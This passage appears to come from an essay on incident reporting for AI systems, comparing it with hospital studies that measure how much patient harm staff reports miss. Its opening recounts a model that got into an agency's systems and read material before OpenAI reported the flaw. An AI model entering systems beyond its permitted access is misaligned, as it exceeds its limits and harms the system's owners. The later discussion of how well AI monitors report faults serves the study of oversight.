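OpenAI then reported the flaw as an ordinary outsider would, by writing to an address for tip-offs from the public. Its message explained how the model had got in, what it had read and what it had apparently left alone, and offered supporting evidence, which is most of what a good flaw report contains. OpenAI sent it at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and nobody read it until the agency's daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. Once staff had read it, they began repairs while they were still checking the claim, and confirmed the vulnerability within four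 days. The clear report probably helped, but only after someone had opened the inbox.

### What hospitals have measured

For decades, hospitals have asked staff to report mistakes and injuries. Researchers have measured what those reports miss by finding cases of harm in patients' records and checking which ones anyone had reported. This gives them a count of harm cases, whether or not they were reported. AI developers do not publish a comparable total.

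The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services ran one of the most useful of these studies, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Reviewers had identified 293 cases in which hospital care harmed Medicare patients, and the inspector general's staff asked the hospitals what they had done about each one.

| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
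|---|---|---|
| Harm found in patients' records | 293 | |
| Staff reported it | 40 | 14% |
| The hospital investigated | 28 | 70% |
| The hospital changed a policy or practice | 5 | 18% |

Five changes from 293 cases is a rate of 1.7%, which happens to be close to the 2.25% in the invented chain of steps from anomaly to fix. The largest loss came before staff filed a report; once they had filed one, the hospital usually investigated.

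Not every case called for a change. Reviewers in an earlier part of the same project judged that about 44% of the harm was preventable. At that rate, around 129 of the 293 cases were preventable, and five changes would be about 4% of those. A hospital may also have learned from a case without changing a policy, for example by reminding a ward of an existing rule.

Staff seem to have left events unreported mainly because they did not think of them as reportable, rather than out of fear. In 62% of all the cases, hospital administrators said that staff would not have regarded the event as something to report. In another 25%, staff normally reported such events but had not done so this time. The inspector general recommended that health agencies draw up a list of reportable events. This suggests that a page of examples might produce more reports from AI monitors than another promise of confidentiality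 would, though raters at contractors have less job security than most nurses.

Other studies found similar or worse rates. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm in three American hospitals and found 393 events in total, four of them through voluntary reports. Sari and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, examined 1,006 admissions to an English hospital and found 324 incidents, of which staff had reported only 54.

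However, 21 of those 54 incidents appeared only in the reports, not in the patients' notes. Replacing human monitors with logs could miss similar incidents, since a car's log, like a patient's notes, records a great deal but not everything that a person present notices. Relying on reports alone is also risky, since the same hospital's reporting system picked up only six of the 110 admissions in which a patient came to harm.

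It is less certain that reporting makes patients safer. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that reports changed how hospitals worked, but little that these changes improved patients' health or the organisation's culture. Such improvements would be hard to detect, because serious harm from any one cause is rare and hospitals change many things at once. The same question would be harder to answer for AI developers, who change their systems even more often. But they could repeat the simpler part of the hospital research now by sampling known faults from their logs and counting how many their monitors had reported.
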